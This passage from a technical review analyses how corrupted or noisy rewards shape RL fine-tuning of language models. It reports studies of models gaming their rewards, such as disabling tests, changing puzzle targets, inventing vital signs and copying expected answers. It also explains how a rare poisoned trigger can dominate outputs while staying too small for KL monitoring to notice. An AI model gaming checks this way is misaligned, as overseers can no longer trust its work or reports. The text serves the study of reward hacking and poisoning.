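These calculations concern one prompt at a time. The full objective averages over prompts, but the best policy for each prompt depends only on the reference probabilities and scores of the responses to that prompt, not on how often users send it.

At the optimum, therefore, a trigger in the prompt is no less effective for being rare. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and that the earlier figures apply to those prompts (p = 0.001, b = 1, β = 0.1). The optimal policy shows the target behavior in 96% of its responses to them. Its divergence from the reference policy is about 6.4 nats on these prompts, but this raises the average over all prompts by only 0.0006 nats, too little for a developer monitoring the average to notice. Any protection has to come from the training process, which may rarely or never sample the triggered prompts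 and which updates parameters shared by all prompts. If the trigger is in the response instead, its rarity lowers p and so raises the threshold, but only logarithmically.

A behavior's average rate across prompts can mislead about how much a wrong reward will amplify it. If a model shows the behavior 3% of the time on every prompt, a one-point reward bonus at β = 0.1 would raise that rate to more than 99%. If a model always shows it on 3% of prompts and never on the others, the average would stay at 3%, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

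Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, computed the optimum exactly for a real language model. They gave a Qwen model trivia questions in which the user said they believed a wrong answer, and allowed it to give only the correct answer or the user's. A second copy of the model judged the responses and was told to reward agreement with the user. The first model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting its probabilities by the judge's scores, with β = 0.25 in the notation used here, raised this to 37.7%. With only two possible answers, they could calculate this result directly, so it was not an artifact of training.

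Checking the judge on the model's ordinary output would have been a poor way to find the problem, because about 97% of that output was correct answers, which the judge did not overrate. When Dandapanthula and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with true ones on 256 randomly drawn answers, the error after tilting was still above 33%. They then drew answers by a method they call envelope sampling, which starts from the policy optimized against the flawed judge and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. Half of the answers drawn this way were wrong, and 256 true scores reduced the error to 2.1%.

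A similar pattern appeared after actual training with DPO. A language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI auditor scored the notes for completeness. The auditor overrated notes with invented vital signs, although nobody had tampered with it. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. Training raised that share to 19.8%, even after the auditor's instructions were revised using eight ordinary notes. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling instead, the share after training was 1.0%. The reference judgments came from another language model, not physicians, so the evidence is stronger for invented vital signs than for overall medical quality.

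### Catastrophic Goodhart

So far the error has had a maximum size, b. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that can be arbitrarily large. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper writes the reward as true quality V plus an error X, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare.

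A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential function e^(−at), and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

Their proof constructs such a policy by making scores above t occur with probability c/t. Since each of these scores exceeds t, they raise the average reward by about c or more. The cost in divergence is roughly

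(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P₀(score > t) )

where P₀ is the probability under the reference policy. Suppose that P₀(score > t) = 1/t³, a heavy tail, and take c = 1. At t = 1,000 the divergence is about 0.013 nats, and at t = 1,000,000 it is about 0.00003 nats. The gain in reward stays at least as large while the penalty vanishes. If P₀(score > t) is e^(−t), which is a light tail, the divergence stays close to 1 nat at both values, because the extreme scores are so much rarer to begin with.

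If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy has almost the same average quality, so its enormous reward comes almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. In the tilting formula, Z becomes infinite, and the objective has no maximum.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, adds that such a policy nearly always behaves like the reference policy but occasionally produces an output with an extreme reward. The post originally said this could make the problem impossible to detect from the policy's behavior. A reader objected that the extreme rewards would have to appear during training, where developers could easily spot them as outliers, and the post now says "difficult" instead.

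The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true quality might improve too.

The KL penalty works much better when the error is light-tailed. A limit on the divergence then also limits the average reward, so a policy cannot earn a huge reward while barely changing. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality rises without bound as β approaches zero.

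They tested two open reward models: a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which means they were light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were too. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

Because random samples seldom reach the extremes, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's own texts averaged 0.33. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The results also concern the total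 reward, and its light tails suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

### Where a targeted bonus fits

A fixed bonus b is bounded, so it can never be heavy-tailed, and the KL penalty therefore limits the damage. If a policy stays within 0.1 nats of the reference policy on a prompt, a behavior that the reference policy produces 0.1% of the time cannot exceed 3.7%, however large the bonus is.

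The guarantee that quality rises requires the error to be independent of true quality. An attacker who rewards harmful compliance violates this condition by adding the error specifically to bad responses. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the response with the highest corrupted score. That response belongs to S if the bonus is larger than the gap in clean score between the best response outside S and the best one inside it. Further optimization then improves the response only among those that show the harmful behavior.

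This kind of failure can occur even when errors don't favor bad responses on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, but occurs only in responses of middling quality. The highest scores then go to middling responses whose errors raise their scores, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises quality above the middling range.

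The corruption can also do harm when independence holds. Suppose that naming the attacker's olive oil is unrelated to a recipe's quality by the developers' own measure. The theorem's conditions can then hold, and the recipes keep getting better on average as β falls. But the odds of naming the brand still grow by a factor of exp(b/β), until nearly every recipe names it. The theorem concerns only average quality, so it does not limit how often a particular behavior appears.

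A targeted bonus is therefore bounded, as in the case where KL regularization helps, but it usually lacks the independence that the theorem for that case requires. It can dominate the output without producing extreme scores that a developer would notice.

### Changing the penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

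D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y)^α · π₀(y)^(1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. A higher α penalizes large increases in the probability of individual responses more heavily. The best policy under a limit on this divergence drops every response that scores below some cutoff t and weights the others by (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) instead of exponentially. If the limit is loose enough, the best policy moves entirely to the top-scoring responses.

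Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward when the reward's tails shrink like exp(−t^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1. For these rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence therefore prevents the unlimited reward gains that Kwa and colleagues found at near-zero KL divergence.

They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward score to the power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserved the ranking of responses but greatly exaggerated extreme scores. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. With the KL penalty, this model's scores first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores generally rose and then leveled off. Orders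 2 and 4 also did better than KL in a second experiment, in which the policy searched for meaningless token sequences that the reward model overrated.

The comparison used β = 1 for every order. Since a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, its penalty at the same β is at least as large. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from stronger regularization, which ordinary KL with a larger β might also have provided.

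Rényi regularization is less clearly helpful when the bonus is bounded. The table shows the highest rate that a behavior starting at 0.1% can reach on one prompt under different limits. The last column is for infinite order, which caps how many times more likely any response can become.

| Divergence allowed (nats) | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
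| 1 | 22% | 4.2% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 53% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 6.91 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under a tight limit on divergence, a higher order allows much less amplification. But moving all probability into S produces a divergence of ln(1/p) at every order, because all the responses in S become more likely by the same factor. Once the limit reaches ln(1/p), changing the order no longer prevents the policy from producing only responses in S. The blog post on catastrophic Goodhart also recommends capping how much more likely any action can become. A tenfold cap would keep this behavior at or below 1%, but it would also prevent training from making a rare good response more than ten times as likely.

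Reversing the direction of the KL divergence can weaken the protection instead. Unlike the standard penalty, the reversed version, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses and charges the trained policy for abandoning them. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some methods, including GRPO, may have estimated the reversed version by accident. They show that its optimum has the form

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

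where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to a rare behavior with bonus b and otherwise equal scores, this gives a rate of approximately 1 − β/b whenever β is smaller than b. The reference rate has almost disappeared from the result. With p = 0.001 and b = 1, the behavior would make up about 50% of the output at β = 0.5, compared with 0.7% under the standard penalty.

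## Can training reward a behavior that the model almost never produces?

A behavior's rarity does little to keep it out of the optimal policy, but training has to find that policy by trial and error. PPO and GRPO learn from responses sampled from the current policy, so a bonus on S has no effect until the policy produces a response in S. A behavior is reachable if the policy produces it often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

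### The chance of sampling it

If each response belongs to S with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.001 and G = 8, this is about 0.8%. In more than 99% of groups, the bonus changes no scores.

| Reference rate p | Chance in a group of 8 | Chance in a group of 64 | Expected number in 128,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 1,280 |
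| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 128 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 13 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.13 |

The last column assumes that p stays constant over a whole training run. A behavior that appears once in a thousand responses would occur often enough that training could reinforce it. One that appears once in a million would have only a 12% chance of occurring at all. If the behavior also depends on a trigger that appears in one training prompt in 100, the 128 expected occurrences in the once-in-a-thousand case fall to about one.

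When a model almost never produces a behavior, luck can decide whether training reinforces it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one of them, researchers ran the same training ten times, with a language model judging the answers to math problems. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Chance discovery of what the judge would accept would explain why only some runs collapsed, although other random differences between the runs could too.

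### How fast a rare behavior grows

A few sightings are not enough, because each one changes the policy only slightly. Policy gradient methods adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average score. The bonus adds b · P(S) to that average, where P(S) is the policy's total probability of producing a response in S. Its contribution to the gradient is therefore

b · ∇P(S) = b · average over sampled responses y of [ 1(y in S) · ∇ log π(y) ]

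where 1(y in S) equals 1 for responses in S and 0 for all others. The right-hand side follows from the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇ log π(y), and it shows that only samples from S carry the bonus into the update.

The simplest policy chooses between two outcomes, S and everything else, and has one adjustable parameter θ, with p = σ(θ). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of the bonus is b · p(1 − p). Following that gradient gives

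dp/dt = p(1 − p) · b · p(1 − p) = b · p² · (1 − p)²

Rarity slows growth in two ways, each of which contributes a factor of p to the growth rate. Samples from S are scarce, and a given change in θ moves a small probability by only a small amount. When p is small, the behavior takes roughly 1/(b · p) to become common, so a behavior that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. The table compares this time with the bonus that the behavior would need at the optimum.

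| Starting rate p | Relative time to reach 50%, with b = 1 | Bonus needed for 50% at the optimum, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 108 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 0.69 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 0.92 |

Lowering the behavior's starting frequency from 10% to 0.01% roughly quadruples the bonus needed at the optimum but multiplies the training time by about 750. A reward that would eventually make the behavior dominant may therefore have no visible effect by the time developers stop training. Most of the growth also comes late. A behavior that starts at 0.1% is still at about 0.2% halfway through the training time needed, and almost 90% of that time has passed before it reaches 1%.

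This calculation leaves out the KL penalty, which is zero at the start and grows only as the policy moves away from the reference policy. It also leaves out competition from other responses. If every response has its own parameter, the parameter for response y changes at the rate

π(y) · ( r(y) − average score )

A response with a probability of 20% that scores 0.2 points above average gets a push of 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). A response with a probability of 0.1% that scores 1 point above average gets a push of 0.001 (0.001 × 1), one-fortieth as large. Training reinforces the common response first, and as the average score rises, the rare response's advantage shrinks.

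Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed the long wait and sudden rise in practice. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions. One language model scored each response for quality, and a second added half a point if the response had a planted feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or praise of the response itself. Each of the eight runs rewarded one feature on one dataset.

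In six runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of these, the feature's rate then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The format feature spread more slowly. It was also the hardest to produce on request; the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A larger bonus did not help much, as going from 20% to 30% of responses took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1 point.

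The policy never exploited the bonus in the remaining two runs, one rewarding blessings in the instruction-following task and the other rewarding the special format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare, which would fit the calculation above.

Within each dataset, the policy also began exploiting a feature earlier if, during the first 60 steps, the feature had appeared more often in good responses than in poor ones. On the instruction-following data, the odds of finding certain words were 1.09 times as high in good responses as in poor ones, and the policy began exploiting them at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. Six runs are too few to separate this effect from that of the features' initial frequency.

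### Two trigger words, two outcomes

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, examined both influences in a setting where they could measure every error exactly. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An automatic checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then changed the checker to accept certain wrong answers. One version rewarded any response containing the word "python", and another rewarded any response containing "Certainly". These words act as triggers, adding a one-point bonus whenever the answer is wrong.

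They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 problems with four responses each, so each run produced 128,000 responses. The table gives the share of new problems that the models solved on the first attempt.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
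| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had different effects because the models used them in different kinds of response. The models began responses with "Certainly" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy stopped improving once nearly every response earned the reward, because when all four responses score the same, none gets an advantage. With "python", the models wrote something resembling a computer program, followed by an invented result. No program ran, and the models lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

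If the measure is how often the trigger appears, optimization amplified both words. Only the harm to accuracy differed.

The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. The random errors affected half of all wrong answers from the start but lowered accuracy by only a few points, while "python" made both models collapse, even though such a trigger may account for very few errors at first. In another test, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted near misses to only the half above or below the true value. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers than the one with the full range but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. They suggest that it taught the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

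To predict the harm, they defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over responses y that contain t

A\* is the advantage a response would have under a checker that makes no errors. C(t) is positive if responses containing the trigger tend to be better than the other responses to the same problem, and negative if they tend to be worse.

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that had appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. The table shows four phrases that illustrate the pattern. Its fourth column is the frequency times the conditional advantage.

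| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 68% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. The model that was rewarded for the phrase "reason step by" kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau, even if they were less common. Phrases that were less common and associated with poor answers tended to fade and do no harm.

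Egashira and colleagues treat conditional advantage and initial frequency as separate factors, while Gupta and Joshi summarize the result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows their product. Since advantages average zero within each group, the product equals the covariance between containing the phrase and having a high true advantage, which is the initial push that accurate scoring alone would give the phrase. In the table, however, the product does not rank the phrases by harm. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but one is about twice as frequent as the other, and the error is harmless for the less frequent phrase but causes a collapse for the more frequent one.

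Competition between the spread of the phrase and the model's progress at solving the problems would explain this jump. The faulty checker never penalizes a response containing the phrase, so the phrase can become rarer only if other responses gain probability faster. At first, most correct answers come from responses without the phrase. If the model learns to solve the problems before the phrase spreads, ordinary responses earn the reward nearly every time and the phrase no longer gives an advantage. A phrase that starts out twice as frequent is more likely to spread before that happens.

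When the checker rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. A model that solves more than half of the problems gets more reward than it would from the word alone at that rate.

Even the less common phrases in this experiment were easy to find. A phrase with a frequency of 5.9% appears in 22% of groups of four. The clearest test of a behavior that the policy almost never produces came from a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It was trained with the same corrupted reward that destroyed the other two models, but it never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy developed much as it did with a perfect checker.

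### How the starting model decides the outcome

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed which behaviors models could reach by changing their fine-tuning data. The models received a number puzzle in one program file and its test in another. They could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The researchers counted any response that passed the test without solving the original puzzle as cheating.

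Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the GRPO training. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, but in 1.2% of these (fewer than 200), o4-mini had cheated without being asked to.

All six models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but cheating began to spread in some of them within 100 steps. It peaked at 80% to 90% of responses in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B and changed nothing else, cheating stayed near zero throughout, so the few bad examples caused the spread, not fine-tuning in general.

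The examples also determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

The other primed models cheated less. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated in fewer than 20% of responses, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. But when 5% of its 2,000 fine-tuning examples were cheats, a higher concentration than before, Llama-3.2-3B went on to cheat about 80% of the time. Those 100 bad examples were fewer than in the larger dataset, so their share seems to have mattered more than their number. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B cheated too rarely for training to reinforce it or learned honest solutions first.

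Khalifa and colleagues' results help explain why Sanderson and colleagues' attack on PPO worked on their larger models only when they poisoned both stages. Poisoned fine-tuning data raises p, without which the policy may never produce a response that earns the bonus. The corrupted reward supplies that bonus, b, which reinforces the behavior during training.

### Measuring reachability before training

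A developer can estimate reachability without training anything, by sampling responses from the reference policy and checking how much their scores differ. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this difference the reward variance: the variance of the scores among the responses that a policy gives to one prompt. They prove that if V is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

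V^(−1/3)

Low reward variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient also cannot grow quickly. This holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks pairs of responses, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and the pairs may include responses that the policy almost never writes. Training with the same reward model can therefore be fast for one language model and extremely slow for another.

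Dilution can arise when a corrupted reward model scores S clearly higher in test pairs but gives almost identical scores to everything the policy generates.

If all clean scores are equal, the variance on one prompt is b² · p(1 − p). Making the behavior ten times rarer then cuts the variance to about a tenth, which roughly doubles the lower bound on training time. In the two-outcome policy, training took ten times as long, so the bound can be far below the true time. However, it covers real language models, although it assumes exact gradients and very small update steps.

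In most training runs the clean scores differ too, so the total variance can be high even when the bonus is out of reach. Splitting the variance into parts avoids this problem. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use such a split to decide when an extra reward will help an AI agent learn. For a bonus on S, it reads

variance of scores = variance of clean scores + b² · p(1 − p) + 2b · covariance of clean score and membership in S

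The second term shows whether the bonus differs at all among the sampled responses. The third, like conditional advantage, shows whether the behavior tends to occur in good or bad responses.

Li and Shi tested their measure on useful rewards rather than corrupted ones, but the same arithmetic applies to both. In software repair, they considered extra credit for the fraction of tests that a program passed. Many capable models passed no tests in any of their early attempts, so every attempt received the same credit and the credit provided no training signal. In theorem proving, attempts often got part of the way, and credit for partial progress provided a signal for all of the early updates that would otherwise have had none, about 16 of the first 40 in each run.

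To look for corruption with this method, a developer needs some idea of what S might be, because they have to recognize the behavior to count it. The number of samples also limits what the method can detect. If 1,000 responses contain no example, the rate is probably below 0.3%, but a behavior with a rate of 0.1% would still appear about 128 times in a run as long as Egashira and colleagues'.

An average over prompts can be misleading here, as it can at the optimum. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the arithmetic problems per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 97.5% of them at least once in 16 attempts, but it solved only 86.2%. A corrupted behavior can be just as uneven across prompts. If it appears only on one prompt in 100, in 10% of the responses to that prompt, its average rate is 0.1%, but the bonus can take hold on those prompts about 75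 times faster than it would at the average rate.

### What brings a rare behavior within reach

Demonstrations are the most direct way to raise p, whether they come from an attacker, careless filtering or the developers. Li and Shi added a few scripted examples of rule-abiding behavior at the start of training, because a reward for following the rules could not reinforce actions that the agent never tried. Without the examples and the matching reward, their agents did not reliably learn to complete tasks and obey the rules.

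When the trigger is in the prompt, the choice of training prompts matters as much as p. Rando and Tramèr's attack therefore relies on developers reusing the prompts from the preference data.

Sampling temperature changes p directly by controlling how evenly the model spreads its choices among possible next words. At temperature T, the odds of one word against another are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. If the target behavior depends on a single choice with a probability of 0.1%, a temperature of 1.5 raises that probability to about 1%, and a temperature of 2 to about 3%. A temperature of 0.5 lowers it to one in a million. But a higher temperature also makes other unlikely words more common. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 53.3% of the arithmetic problems at a temperature of 0.6 and 20.6% at a temperature of 1.

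A rare behavior can also become common enough to be rewarded because training reinforces something similar. Language models use the same parameters for every prompt, so a cooking assistant that learns to recommend a brand of olive oil for salads may begin to recommend it for pasta too. Even training on a single prompt can affect answers to many others. In a University of Michigan study (2026), GRPO training on one example raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, from 79.9 to 92.9, mostly within the first few dozen steps. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0 to 97.8. Guessing would earn more than zero on multiple-choice questions, so Mistral's gain probably includes learning to answer in the expected format.

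Similarity to existing behavior also helped models exploit an error in one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which rewarded wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. The models exploited this error most when the range was around 300, close to the average length they reached with a perfect checker. For most other ranges, fewer than 30% of wrong answers earned the reward, even late in training.

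Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating spread to tasks outside the training. They gave their models programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark and looked only at solutions that passed the visible tests. Another language model, acting as a monitor, classified 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions as cheating before any training and 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number puzzles. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after fine-tuning alone and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models mostly cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests, a different trick from the one that training had rewarded. If a later round of training used a corrupted reward, that behavior would already be common.

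## Why does random reward noise do less harm than a targeted error?

Reinforcement learning can succeed even when many of its rewards are wrong. In one experiment, reversing the rewards on 40% of math questions lowered a model's accuracy by less than four percentage points. The errors in these experiments fell on responses at random and favored no particular behavior. An attacker usually controls only a few percent of the preference data, but a poisoned reward favors the same behavior every time, so these results don't show that poisoning is harmless.

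### How random errors shrink the signal

Most of this research uses automatic checkers, which give a reward of 1 to responses they accept and 0 to those they reject. Let r\* be the reward from a perfect checker and r the reward the policy receives. The false-positive rate f is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate m is the chance that it rejects a correct one.

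Suppose that f is the same for every wrong response and m is the same for every correct one. A wrong response then earns f on average and a correct one earns 1 − m, so

average r = f + (1 − f − m) · r\*

Subtracting a baseline, here the average score of the response's group, removes the constant f and leaves

average of (r − group average of r) = J · (r\* − group average of r\*), where J = 1 − f − m

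Statisticians call J "Youden's index." The formula is exact for methods that only subtract the average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds another factor, as Gupta and Joshi note.

A checker that accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. In a group where a quarter of the responses are correct, a perfect checker would give each correct response an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. With the faulty checker, correct responses earn 0.9 on average, wrong ones earn 0.2, and the group average is 0.375. The average advantages are then 0.525 and −0.175, which are 70% of the originals. The checker may accept a given wrong response once, but over many samples training still discourages all wrong responses equally.

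When J = 0, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward, as happens when the checker accepts responses at random or accepts all of them. When J is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average. For example, a checker that accepts 60% of wrong responses but only 50% of correct ones has J = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and training against it makes the policy worse.

### Testing the sign of J

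Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. If w is the probability of a wrong response and s is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case w changes at a rate proportional to

−J · w² · (1 − w)² / s

This equation is the same as the earlier one for the growth of a rare behavior, except for the division by s and the use of −J in place of the bonus b. The sign of J determines whether wrong responses disappear or become dominant, and its size affects only how fast that happens. By this account, halving J roughly doubles the training needed.

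To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They ran the unit tests and then flipped the results at random, setting the two error rates separately. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

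| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J in every row, but the size of the change matched J less well. At J = −0.1 the wrong responses should have spread slowly, yet the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that its responses may have grown too long and hit the length limit, which counted as failure and pushed J lower. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

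### Reversing whole questions and single responses

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO on 57,000 math problems, again without a KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards of all four sampled answers. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-7B improved from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% on the MATH-500 benchmark. With 40% of questions reversed, it still reached 72.02%. Training collapsed at 50%, where J = 0.

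Llama-3.1-8B was far more fragile than Qwen, and its accuracy fell to zero when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions. J is 0.4 in that case, twice its value in the successful Qwen run, so J alone cannot explain the difference. Lv and colleagues argue that Qwen had already learned to reason before this training and that even its wrong answers contained reasoning worth reinforcing.

Familiarity with the benchmark may also have helped. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60% of each problem, that model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so much of the evidence for noise tolerance comes from one model family.

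Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems, sampling 16 programs for each. They scored each program mainly by the share of three unit tests it passed, and compared four ways of flipping 10% of the test results.

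| What each flip reversed | Best score on 90 other problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one program | 0.864 |
| One test, for one program | 0.854 |

J is 0.8 in all four noisy versions, yet flips that covered the whole group cost about one point and the others about four. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

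(1 − p) · A − p · A = (1 − 2p) · A

so 10% noise leaves the signal at 80% strength. Flips on single programs can instead place a failing program above working ones in the same group. This may explain the difference, although several of the averages come from only two runs.

With whole-group flips, the score late in training stayed within one point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. These estimates are quite uncertain, as the interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score dropped to 0.82 at 40% noise and 0.60 at 50%.

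Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they say their results do not cover checkers with persistent biases. Their runs with language models as judges suggest that the difference between random errors and persistent biases matters. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge, which was asked to predict the test results, reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's ratings rose. Each result comes from a single run.

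### What J leaves out

Random noise can also lower the final accuracy if training includes a KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the initial odds of a wrong response by exp(−J/β), so a smaller J leaves more errors however long training lasts. If half of the responses are wrong at first and β = 0.1, the optimal policy is wrong 0.005% of the time with a perfect checker (J = 1), 0.09% at J = 0.7 and 4.7% at J = 0.3. Gupta and Joshi suggest that a KL penalty and a fixed training budget help explain why one study of random flips found losses of up to 30.7 points.

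A more serious problem with using J to judge poisoned rewards is that it averages over the policy's current responses, so it can change during training even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing a certain keyword, and 1% of wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.99. If training raises that share to half of the wrong answers, J falls to 0.5, and if all of them contain the keyword, J is zero.

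A wrong answer with the keyword can earn more than a correct answer even when J is high. If the same checker also rejects 10% of ordinary correct answers, J starts at 0.89, but an ordinary correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong answer with the keyword earns 1. Egashira and colleagues found that random errors did little harm while a keyword ruined two models, and they warn against predicting the outcome from J for this reason.

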